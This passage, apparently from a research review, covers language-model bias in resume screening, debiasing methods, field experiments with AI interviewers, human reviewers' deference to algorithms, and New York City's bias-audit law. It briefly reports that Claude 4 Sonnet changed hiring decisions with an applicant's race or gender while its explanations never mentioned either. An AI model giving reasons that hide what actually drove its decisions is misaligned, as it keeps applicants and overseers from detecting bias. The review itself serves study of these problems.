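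Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, while Gao and colleagues tested chat models. An embedding covers the whole resume, including the name, so a name can shift the similarity score even though it is irrelevant to the job. Chat models go through further training that discourages open discrimination, but Gaebler and colleagues point out that this training may introduce biases of its own. A Knowledge at Wharton article on the same research raises the possibility of overcorrection. Wilson and Caliskan's results therefore provide little evidence about chat models, and Gao and colleagues' results don't show that ranking applicants with embeddings is unbiased.

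### Age, disability and combinations of groups

Researchers have tested race and gender far more than any other trait. Kline and colleagues found that human employers penalized applicants by 0.6 points when their graduation dates implied they were over 40. *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a meta-analysis of hiring experiments from 2005 to 2020 in which discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

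Evidence on how language models treat older applicants is limited. The three models in *Minimal But Conditional* seemed to prefer applicants who looked more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the resumes were built. The remaining preference was modest and appeared when the prompt was casual. Age is difficult to test with paired resumes because older applicants normally have longer work histories. If both resumes list ten years of experience, the older applicant has an unexplained gap, but if the older applicant's resume lists more, the two resumes are no longer equal.

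*Before a Human Reads the Name* cites an experiment in which GPT-4 ranked a resume lower when it included disability-related awards. This is worrying because awards normally make a resume stronger, though GPT-4 is now an old model. None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of a career break, for example to raise children or recover from an illness.

Separate averages for race and gender can also hide bias against particular combinations of the two. In Wilson and Caliskan's simulation, the embedding models favoured white men over Black men in every test, and favoured Black men over Black women in only 14.8% of tests. A 2025 study of about 361,000 resumes, also cited in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. If Black women gain about as much as Black men lose, the overall race gap can be close to zero even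 when Black men are at a clear disadvantage.

### Reducing the bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using real IT resumes with names that signalled race and gender. In a simple setup, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

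The gaps returned when the prompt looked more like a real employer's. Karvonen and Marks added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of applicants. The gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black applicants and women. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral Small's race gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deleting phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. All of these prompts included an anti-bias instruction, which may have contributed to the preference.

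Asking for reasons first didn't reliably remove the gap. It did so for the three commercial models with Meta's description, but the gap returned when the prompt also required the top 10%. *Small Changes, Big Impact* reports that asking for a rationale helped some models and made others worse.

Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either one. A recruiter could therefore detect the bias only by comparing outcomes, not by reading the model's reasons.

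*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that fairness prompts also failed with Gemma and LLaMA models. With some of the prompts, the models rejected every applicant. Rejecting everyone brings the gap to zero but is useless for hiring, so a debiasing test also has to check acceptance rates.

#### Editing the model's internal representation

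Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes as it processes text. They first ran the model on a separate set of invented decisions about Black and white people, and averaged the activity for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction u that tracks race. They then moved every new activity v to a neutral point along that direction:

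v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The dot product v · u measures how far the activity lies along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose the average is 4 for white names and 2 for Black names, so b is 3. If a resume measures 3.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 along that direction and changes nothing else. If a resume measures 2.1, the edit adds 0.9, so it also ends up at 3. The same edit was made for gender, in every layer of the model.

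This edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setup, and usually to under 1. When resumes signalled race through a college instead of a name, models had favoured applicants with ties to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced that gap too, even though Karvonen and Marks had derived the edit from other material.

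The edit lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, though the other three models lost about 1 point or less. In the setups without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, but a similar share doesn't prove that the model still accepts the best-qualified people. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so an employer can use it on an open-weight model but not on GPT or Claude through the usual commercial service. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants, and only men and women.

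#### Hiding the name

An employer can also remove the name before giving the resume to the model. This is easy with a parsed resume, since the name has its own field, though it may also appear in an email address or a file name. It is harder if a vision-language model evaluates an image of the page, because someone would have to cover the name and any photograph.

Rozado found that men and women were treated equally when he replaced their names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and switched the labels between them. This was inevitable because he had assigned the genders at random and nothing else in the resumes reflected them. Real resumes contain other clues to race and gender. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and similar signals from the teaching applications, the models could still infer both accurately, and the groups' relative selection rates changed little. Hiding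 names should stop a model from reacting to the name itself, but the rest of the resume still contains information about the applicant's background.

### What name swaps leave out

A model could pass every test that changes only the name and still put one group at a disadvantage. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of software that deletes names before scoring applicants, which would have a callback gap of zero but could still mark people down for the college they attended. A postcode, a club or a way of writing can also act as a proxy for race or gender.

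Changing the proxy as well doesn't fully solve this, because an applicant's college is a clue to their race but may also reflect their training. If a model prefers one college over another, a paired-resume test can't show how much of the preference is justified. That would take evidence on how well graduates of each college do in the job.

Most of the experiments also start from clean text, with the name spelled correctly. If a parser misreads unusual names more often, or loses more of the work history of people who have had many short jobs, the harm occurs before the model evaluates the resume, so a test of the model alone would miss it. To detect this, an employer would have to submit the paired resumes as files through the upload page that applicants use.

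The researchers wrote their own prompts and did not test the products that employers buy. A vendor might use an older model, add its own instructions, combine the model's score with keyword filters, or rank applicants with embeddings first. Karvonen and Marks found that a few sentences about the company can create a gap of several points, so a good result for Claude or GPT on its own doesn't carry over to a product built on it.

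## Field experiments in real hiring and studies of human reviewers

Field experiments can give some evidence of whether the people a model picks turn out to be good employees, which tests with invented applicants can't. Researchers randomly assign applicants for real vacancies to different screening methods, then compare who gets an offer, who accepts it and who stays. Few employers have allowed these experiments. The best experiment on resume screening predates modern language models, while the newer ones mostly test AI interviews, which collect information that isn't on the resume.

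### An algorithm that chose software engineers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers at one location. A parser sorted each resume into education, work history and skills, and an algorithm used these fields and the other words on the page to predict whether the applicant would get an offer. The algorithm was trained on several hundred thousand applications the company had received over four years.

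The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically. The other half and everyone with a lower score went to the company's recruiters as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

The applicants who matter most for the comparison are those whom the algorithm approved but the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill estimated their success rate from the difference between the two halves:

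success rate = (offer rate with automatic interviews − offer rate without) / (interview rate with − interview rate without)

Recruiters chose to interview about 50% of the approved applicants. Offering every approved applicant an interview automatically raised this to about 80%, and the remaining applicants had withdrawn. Of the additional people interviewed, 37% got an offer. For 400 approved applicants, that would mean about 120 more interviews and 44 more offers.

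These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those whom both the algorithm and the recruiters selected. About 87% of those offered a job accepted, also a higher rate than usual. On the job, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure because a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer, but colleagues reviewed all new code, which should have limited padding.

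Cowgill reports that the algorithm led the company to hire more women, more racial minorities and more people without referrals or elite degrees, but gives no percentages. The paper is an unfinished draft, with a placeholder where it should compare the algorithm's extra picks with the applicants whom only the recruiters liked. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether the algorithm or the recruiters chose better.

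The algorithm also could only add interviews, and recruiters still considered everyone with a low score. The result is therefore good evidence for using an algorithm to find applicants whom recruiters overlook, but much weaker evidence for using one to reject applicants.

### How an algorithm can beat the people it learned from

Cowgill uses a mathematical model to explain why the company's algorithm might not repeat the recruiters' mistakes, even though it learned from past hiring decisions.

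Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two applicants, one from an elite college and one from a little-known college. Applicants from the little-known college would pass the interview 60% of the time and those from the elite college 30%, but the recruiter wrongly prefers the elite college. In a share q of these choices, though, the recruiter picks the other applicant because of a change of mood or some other irrelevant influence.

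The company's data show who got an offer, but not who had an interview. An applicant whom nobody interviewed looks the same as one who failed. The success rates that the algorithm learns are therefore:

little-known college = q × 0.60

elite college = (1 − q) × 0.30

The algorithm then always picks the applicant from the college with the higher rate. The outcome depends on how inconsistent the recruiter was:

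| Recruiter picks little-known college (q) | Learned rate, little-known | Learned rate, elite | Algorithm always picks | Recruiter's picks who pass | Algorithm's picks who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 18% | little-known | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 12% | 24% | elite | 36% | 30% |
| 0% | 0% | 30% | elite | 30% | 30% |

At 40%, the recruiter's inconsistency works like an accidental experiment, and the data contain enough successes from the little-known college for the algorithm to overcome the bias. At 20%, the data contain too few, and the algorithm does worse than the recruiter because it never makes the recruiter's occasional good choice. If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the data contain no variation to learn from, so the algorithm copies the bias. The algorithm goes from worse than the recruiter to better when q passes one third.

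In this example, if the company also recorded who had an interview, the algorithm could compare pass rates among interviewees and would find the true rates of 60% and 30%, even when q is 20%.

The explanation holds only if the recruiter's inconsistency is unrelated to the applicant's ability. If the recruiter picked people from the little-known college only after an impressive phone call, the data would make the college's other applicants look better than they are. Biased interviewers cause a different problem, because the offers then understate how good some applicants are. Cowgill shows that if this bias is strong enough, no amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview can correct it.

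An algorithm that corrects a recruiter's bias will often make different decisions from that recruiter, so a close match with past decisions can be a bad sign. An employer that chooses software by how well it reproduces its old decisions could choose the wrong product.

This account also doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model that receives a resume and a job description, because the model hasn't learned from the employer's own interview results. Cowgill's findings therefore give no particular reason to expect it to beat the employer's recruiters.

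### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

When an algorithm makes every decision consistently, it removes the accidental experiments it learned from. To keep learning, the employer has to interview some applicants because their chances are uncertain. Researchers call this exploration.

A common method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's estimated chance of success:

score = estimated pass rate + 2 × standard error

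Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 people with a familiar background, of whom 30% passed, and ten with an unusual background, of whom two passed. The standard errors are about 2.3 and 12.6 percentage points, so adding two standard errors to each pass rate gives scores of 34.6% and 45.3%. The algorithm would interview more people with the unusual background even though their estimated pass rate is lower. If 20 of the first 100 pass, their score drops to 28% and the algorithm goes back to the familiar group. If 35 pass, the employer has found a good source of applicants that an ordinary algorithm would have ignored.

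Li, Raymond and Bergman tested an exploring algorithm on nearly 90,000 applications to one Fortune 500 company over 40 months, according to an article by MIT Sloan. They compared it with the company's own decisions and with two ordinary algorithms, one that never changed and one that updated after every 100 applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), summarising the result in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, say the algorithms would have picked applicants with more hiring potential than the company's recruiters did.

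This was a simulation with past applications, so it didn't lead to any interviews. The company had rejected about 95% of applicants at the resume stage, so interview results exist for only about 4,500 people. The researchers had to estimate the results for everyone else, which is a serious limitation for a method meant mainly to pick people the company usually passes over.

Exploration also takes interviews away from applicants with better estimated chances. It makes most sense for employers that hire repeatedly for the same job, because they can use what they learn. An employer filling a single vacancy gets little benefit.

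### AI interviews in a call-centre business

AI interviewers can help an employer choose better even when people make the hiring decisions. Jabarian and Henkel tested this in *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) with a recruitment company that hires customer service workers in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an AI voice agent built on a language model, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

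Most of these applicants had little or no prior screening. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. After the interview, every applicant took a standard test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

| Outcome, as a share of all assigned applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
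| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after one month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more job starts and eight more people still working at the company after a month. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the company's recruiters had expected AI interviews to do no better, and nearly half had predicted worse retention.

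Jabarian and Henkel describe the last result as a 17% increase in retention, but the AI interviews got more people into the job without making them more likely to stay. In both groups, about 82% of the people who started work were still there after a month.

The AI interviews were more thorough. Half covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. But recruiters may also have judged them differently. They scored their own interviews in the human group and the AI's interviews in the AI group, where they gave fewer low scores. If they were simply more lenient, more of the new employees might have left, but that didn't happen. In a newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also find no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

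About 5% of applicants in the AI group refused to continue with a machine, and 7% of the interviews had technical failures. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones. The employer therefore doesn't save all of the interviewing time.

In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and it measured whether applicants felt discriminated against, not how many women got jobs.

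When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. An employer could use that choice as information about the applicant. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, based on the same experiment, in which using this information improves the employer's decisions but leaves weaker applicants worse off than random assignment would. Applicants who pick the AI because it is available at midnight may not realise that their choice could count against them.

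### Interview reports as a check on resumes

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters who had only resumes with recruiters who also had a report from an AI interview. The jobs were junior technical roles on the recruitment platform micro1, which makes the AI interviewer and employs two of the four researchers.

In one experiment, 1,108 applicants for four jobs completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who didn't. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom then interviewed the 140 people on the shortlists. About 46% of those picked with the report passed this interview, compared with 29% of those picked without it. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to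 zero to about twice the estimate.

The other experiment covered a whole hiring process for a junior web developer, with 34,493 applicants. The platform invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Each group yielded a shortlist of 35 people. Nineteen people on the AI group's shortlist passed the final interview, compared with 12 on the resume group's.

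A difference of seven people is weak evidence despite the large number of applicants. By the researchers' test, chance would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, although the result is statistically clearer after adjusting for the applicants' characteristics. The AI group also started with nearly three times as many applicants, which may have made it easier to find 35 good ones. Aka and colleagues estimate that the larger pool could account for up to 4.5 of the 20 percentage points.

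The recruiters without reports relied on a weak resume score based on keywords. The people they shortlisted averaged 92 on a scale where the highest score was 96.5, so the score could hardly separate one strong resume from another. The comparison doesn't show how the interview would do against a good language model reading the same resumes.

Some applicants listed skills that they didn't demonstrate in the interviews, a problem that better resume parsing can't fix because even a perfect parser would copy those skills into the database. In the larger experiment, about 21% of the applicants who completed an interview listed at least one required skill, such as the programming language JavaScript, but got the AI's lowest possible rating for it. An outside developer checked 180 of the AI's skill ratings and agreed with 96% of them on whether the applicant had shown any ability.

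Only 25% of invited applicants completed the interview. Aka and colleagues estimate that the process saved recruiters 78 hours and took about 4,170 hours of applicants' time, or 53 hours for each recruiter hour saved.

### Who drops out and who makes the shortlist

Avery and colleagues measured the dropout directly, using 3,296 applicants for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. They randomly assigned applicants to a one-way interview, in which people record answers without an interviewer, a live online interview, or no interview. One-way interviews lowered the share of people who continued by 45 percentage points, a relative drop of about 53%. Live interviews lowered it by 17 points, but that group had only 94 people.

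Some of the best-qualified applicants left. Women were also 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a one-way interview. A separate experiment with over 600 people suggested that applicants saw these interviews as less fair and expected more competition.

Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 interviews. The AI's shortlists had over 10 percentage points more women than the recruiters' shortlists, and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities. The higher share of women could more than offset the effect of women dropping out. If equal numbers of men and women applied and about 40% completed the interview, the 5.1-point difference in completion rates would reduce women's share of the interviews from 50% to about 47%.

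Avery and colleagues tested whether the AI judged people better, which a larger share of women or minorities doesn't show by itself. They looked up applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found that the AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores or resume-based measures at predicting who had found a job, who was employed and how senior they were.

The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they scored the later ones. Both effects were weaker in the AI's scores. However, most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so some applicants may have found work partly because the same software scored them highly for other employers. Having a job a year later is also not the same as doing the advertised job well.

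### Why one employer's results may not apply to another

The employer in Cowgill's experiment had no fixed number of openings and made an offer to everyone who passed. The company in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment also hired anyone above a certain standard, because its clients constantly needed staff. An employer with one vacancy has to identify the single best applicant, and may gain little from finding more acceptable ones. These experiments provide little evidence on whether an algorithm would rank applicants correctly for a single vacancy.

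The benefit may also shrink as more employers adopt the same methods. Cowgill's extra applicants were less likely to have competing offers, presumably because other companies had overlooked them too. If every company used a similar algorithm, these applicants would have more offers. Cowgill's applicants also didn't know about the algorithm, which counted words such as "served" and "directed". Applicants who knew this could add those words, or have a language model do it.

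Aka and colleagues found that interview reports improved predictions much more for junior jobs than for more senior ones, where a long work history already provides a lot of information. They therefore regard their results as the upper end of what AI interviews can achieve. Customer service work depends heavily on how people speak, so a voice interview is close to a sample of the job itself, which it isn't for payroll work.

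Employers that agree to such experiments may also be unusual, since a company that doubts its software is less likely to let researchers publish the results. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study, and micro1 helped evaluate its own product. The findings may still be right, but independent replications at other companies would make them much more convincing.

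No published field experiment appears to have compared a current language model with recruiters at screening resumes and then followed the people hired. *AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali, 2026), a trial registered in August, may do so. An AI tool assesses some applicants' resumes before recruiters make the final decision, and the trial is designed to measure both who gets selected and how well they work.

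### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

In most of these experiments, a person made the final decision. Employers often cite human review as a safeguard, but it works only if reviewers notice the machine's mistakes and are willing to overrule it.

Cowgill tested how much a recommendation influences reviewers. Recruiters who didn't know the algorithm's choice agreed with it on 60% of the approved applicants who hadn't withdrawn. When they knew that the algorithm had recommended an interview, they agreed on 85%, although nobody had told them how the algorithm worked or how accurate it was. Some may not have bothered to object, because objecting wouldn't have cancelled the interview.

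Deferring to the algorithm was sensible in this case. The recruiters' ratings predicted to some extent who would pass the interview, but they did not improve the prediction once Cowgill took the algorithm's score into account. Deferring would do harm if the algorithm were wrong.

In a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen resumes for 16 high- and low-status occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI models that preferred applicants of a particular race. Norton (2026) reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* that people followed the biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. The participants weren't choosing their own future colleagues, so recruiters with more at stake might check more carefully. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that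 human review will remove a model's bias.

People don't defer to AI in every setting, though overruling it doesn't necessarily improve the decision. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and judges frequently overrode them.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Applicants answered multiple-choice questions, and an algorithm turned the answers into a recommendation that managers could ignore. According to an earlier version of the paper, the test reached the companies' 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that didn't yet.

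Testing increased the time that new employees stayed by about 15%, according to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*. Managers who overruled the test more often ended up with employees who left sooner. Nobody randomly assigned managers to overrule the test, so something else may have caused the difference. For example, a manager with an unpopular location might have to hire people with low scores because nobody else will take the job. The test also collected new answers from applicants, so its success is weak evidence for scores based on resumes.

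A recommendation can also correct a reviewer's bias. In an earlier field experiment, Avery and colleagues found that evaluators scored women lower than men, and that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed the gap. Reviewers can therefore adopt a fairer model's judgments as well as a biased model's preferences, so the model's quality matters more than the presence of a reviewer.

Human and automated checks may catch different mistakes. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes experiments in which human checkpoints and stricter instructions to the model reduced different kinds of unsupported claims in resumes, though neither removed every subtle error. The review also cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This reaction is a benefit, but applicants may feel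 better about a review even if it never reverses a wrong decision.

An employer could test its reviewers much as Cowgill did, by showing some of them the machine's recommendations and having others judge similar applicants without them. A large difference between the two groups' decisions would mean that the reviewers are mostly approving what the machine recommends. The sample should include applicants the software rejected, since a process like Tennessee's shows reviewers only those who passed. Interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants would also show how many could have done well and give the algorithm better training data.

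## Audits and surveys of screening systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far used resumes, prompts or employers that researchers selected. An audit of a tool in use relies on the records of real applicants to compare how often the tool advances people from different groups. Surveys estimate how many employers let such tools reject people.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

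A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 200 men and 44 of 200 women:

selection rate for men = 60 / 200 = 30%

selection rate for women = 44 / 200 = 22%

impact ratio for women = 22 / 30 ≈ 0.73

Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, calls this a rule of thumb. A low ratio can lead to an investigation, but it doesn't prove illegal discrimination.

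The difference in this example could also be chance. A common check divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, using the overall selection rate of 26%:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.8

The usual cutoff for z is 1.96, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule even though the difference in selection rates is not statistically significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 5.8.

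The impact ratio depends on the share of applicants who advance as well as on the callback gap, so a tool that advances nearly everyone is very unlikely to fail the four-fifths rule. Among Bertrand and Mullainathan's human employers, a race gap of about 3 points produced a ratio of 0.67. GPT-3.5's race gap in Gao and colleagues' test was only about a point smaller, but its ratio was 0.98 because it advanced over 90% of applicants.

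The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications. If a job requires a licence that fewer women hold, a tool that checks licences perfectly could still score 0.73. If female applicants are better qualified on average, a ratio of 1 could hide bias against them. Paired-resume tests avoid this problem, but they don't use the employer's real applicants.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, its law on bias audits of automated employment tools, since July 2023. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law also requires employers to publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

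An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require figures for age or disability. It also doesn't set a minimum ratio, and as Gaebler and colleagues point out, it imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity.

Many tools give scores instead of yes/no decisions. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other would score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the selection rates would be about 11.7% and 8.2%, a ratio of 0.70.

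Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The law applies if the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion reached by other means. An employer can therefore conclude that its tool is exempt because recruiters give the score no more weight than their own reading of the resume.

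*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. An audit of a scoring model alone would miss applicants whom a knockout question had already rejected.

### What the published audits contain

The audits are hard to find. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that took hundreds of hours over about 18 months and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier search that found 13 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

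Neither count measures how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit may have no covered tool or may have decided it has none. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

In Wright and colleagues' sample, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. Each report contains many ratios, so the remaining 4% amounts to about one low ratio per report. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

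Employers that expect a bad audit result have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, so the published audits may come from employers with better results than most.

Missing data make the ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate if everyone with missing data belonged to that group:

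lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

In the earlier example, suppose the tool also screened 100 people who didn't give their sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be from 15% (44/300) to 48% (144/300). Compared with the men's 30%, that gives a ratio between 0.49 and 1.6.

By this method, 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. The method makes an extreme assumption, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the missing people were distributed like the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

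Small groups cause a similar problem. If the most selected group has a selection rate of 30%, a group of ten applicants has a ratio of 1 when three are selected and 0.67 when two are. The law lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants with no published ratio.

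About 16% of the audit reports used test data, which the law permits when an employer has too few real hiring records. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the audit couldn't detect bias in the tool.

The law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit based on real applicants may include few or none of the employer's own. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in the audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue, and think the results probably came from the same analyses. Readers of one company's audit often couldn't tell how much of the data came from that company.

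### Enforcement by the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in report 2024-N-6 of December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

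The city relied on complaints to find violations, but many complaints probably never reached it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

The Comptroller's findings mean that the city's approval of an audit was not a reliable sign of its quality. They are not evidence that the tools were biased, because the Comptroller's staff checked whether companies followed the law.

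### One vendor's tool at 156 employers

Researchers rarely get a vendor's records, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications from one vendor, pymetrics. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Pymetrics screened applicants using online games instead of resumes. The games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then labelled each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

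Bommasani and colleagues first pooled all the positions, as in a vendor-wide audit, and then examined each one separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to the white rate | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications that went to those positions |
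|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled data, yet a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed it. Pooling can hide such differences because a low ratio at one position and a high ratio at another cancel out. If one job advances 80% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and another job of the same size does the reverse, the pooled ratio is 1.

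About 44% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, even though very few positions had adverse impact against women as a whole.

These results strongly support auditing each position separately. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance on Local Law 144 appears to merge positions and even employers. But about 60% of the applicants hadn't given their race. The data also don't show who would have done the job well, so the low ratios could reflect bias in the models, real differences in how well applicants suited the jobs, or both.

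### Whether the same people fail everywhere

If many employers use the same tool, an applicant whom it underrates may be rejected by all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed more generally that employers' decisions become more alike when their systems share components.

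The pymetrics data allow a test because they follow the same person across employers. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If each decision were independent, the chance that someone who applied to four positions would fail at all of them would be roughly:

0.418⁴ ≈ 3%

The observed figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, compared with about 0.02% if the decisions had been independent and made at the average rate. Bommasani and colleagues also calculated this more carefully, using each position's own rejection rate, and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce.

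The 4% figure for ten applications, which appears in the paper's abstract, is based on only the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. About 84% of all applicants applied only once, so these results don't apply to them.

This is partly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache or a slow connection, those results would count in every application they made during that period. Some employers also shared a model, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

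However, an applicant can be rejected everywhere without any shared software, because independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. The calculation from chance treats all applicants to a position as equally likely to succeed, so it can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by running the same analysis on Kline and colleagues' field experiment, where 108 companies made their own decisions. The share of applicants who failed everywhere was close to what would be expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues had invented the applicants and deliberately made them similarly appealing, so the companies had few differences in quality to agree on. A fairer comparison would follow real applicants across employers that use unrelated screening methods.

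A simulation suggests that very few people are rejected everywhere they apply. Pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Since nobody applies to 495 jobs, the researchers also limited each person to a more realistic set of positions. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

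If many employers used the same language model to read resumes, the effect could be similar, but the pymetrics results can't show how large it would be. Different language models often rate the same resume differently, as they did in *AutoScreen-FW*, so an applicant whom one model underrates may do better with another. Applicants would lose some of that chance if most employers chose the same model, though its ratings could still vary because employers would give it different job descriptions and instructions.

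### How many employers screen automatically

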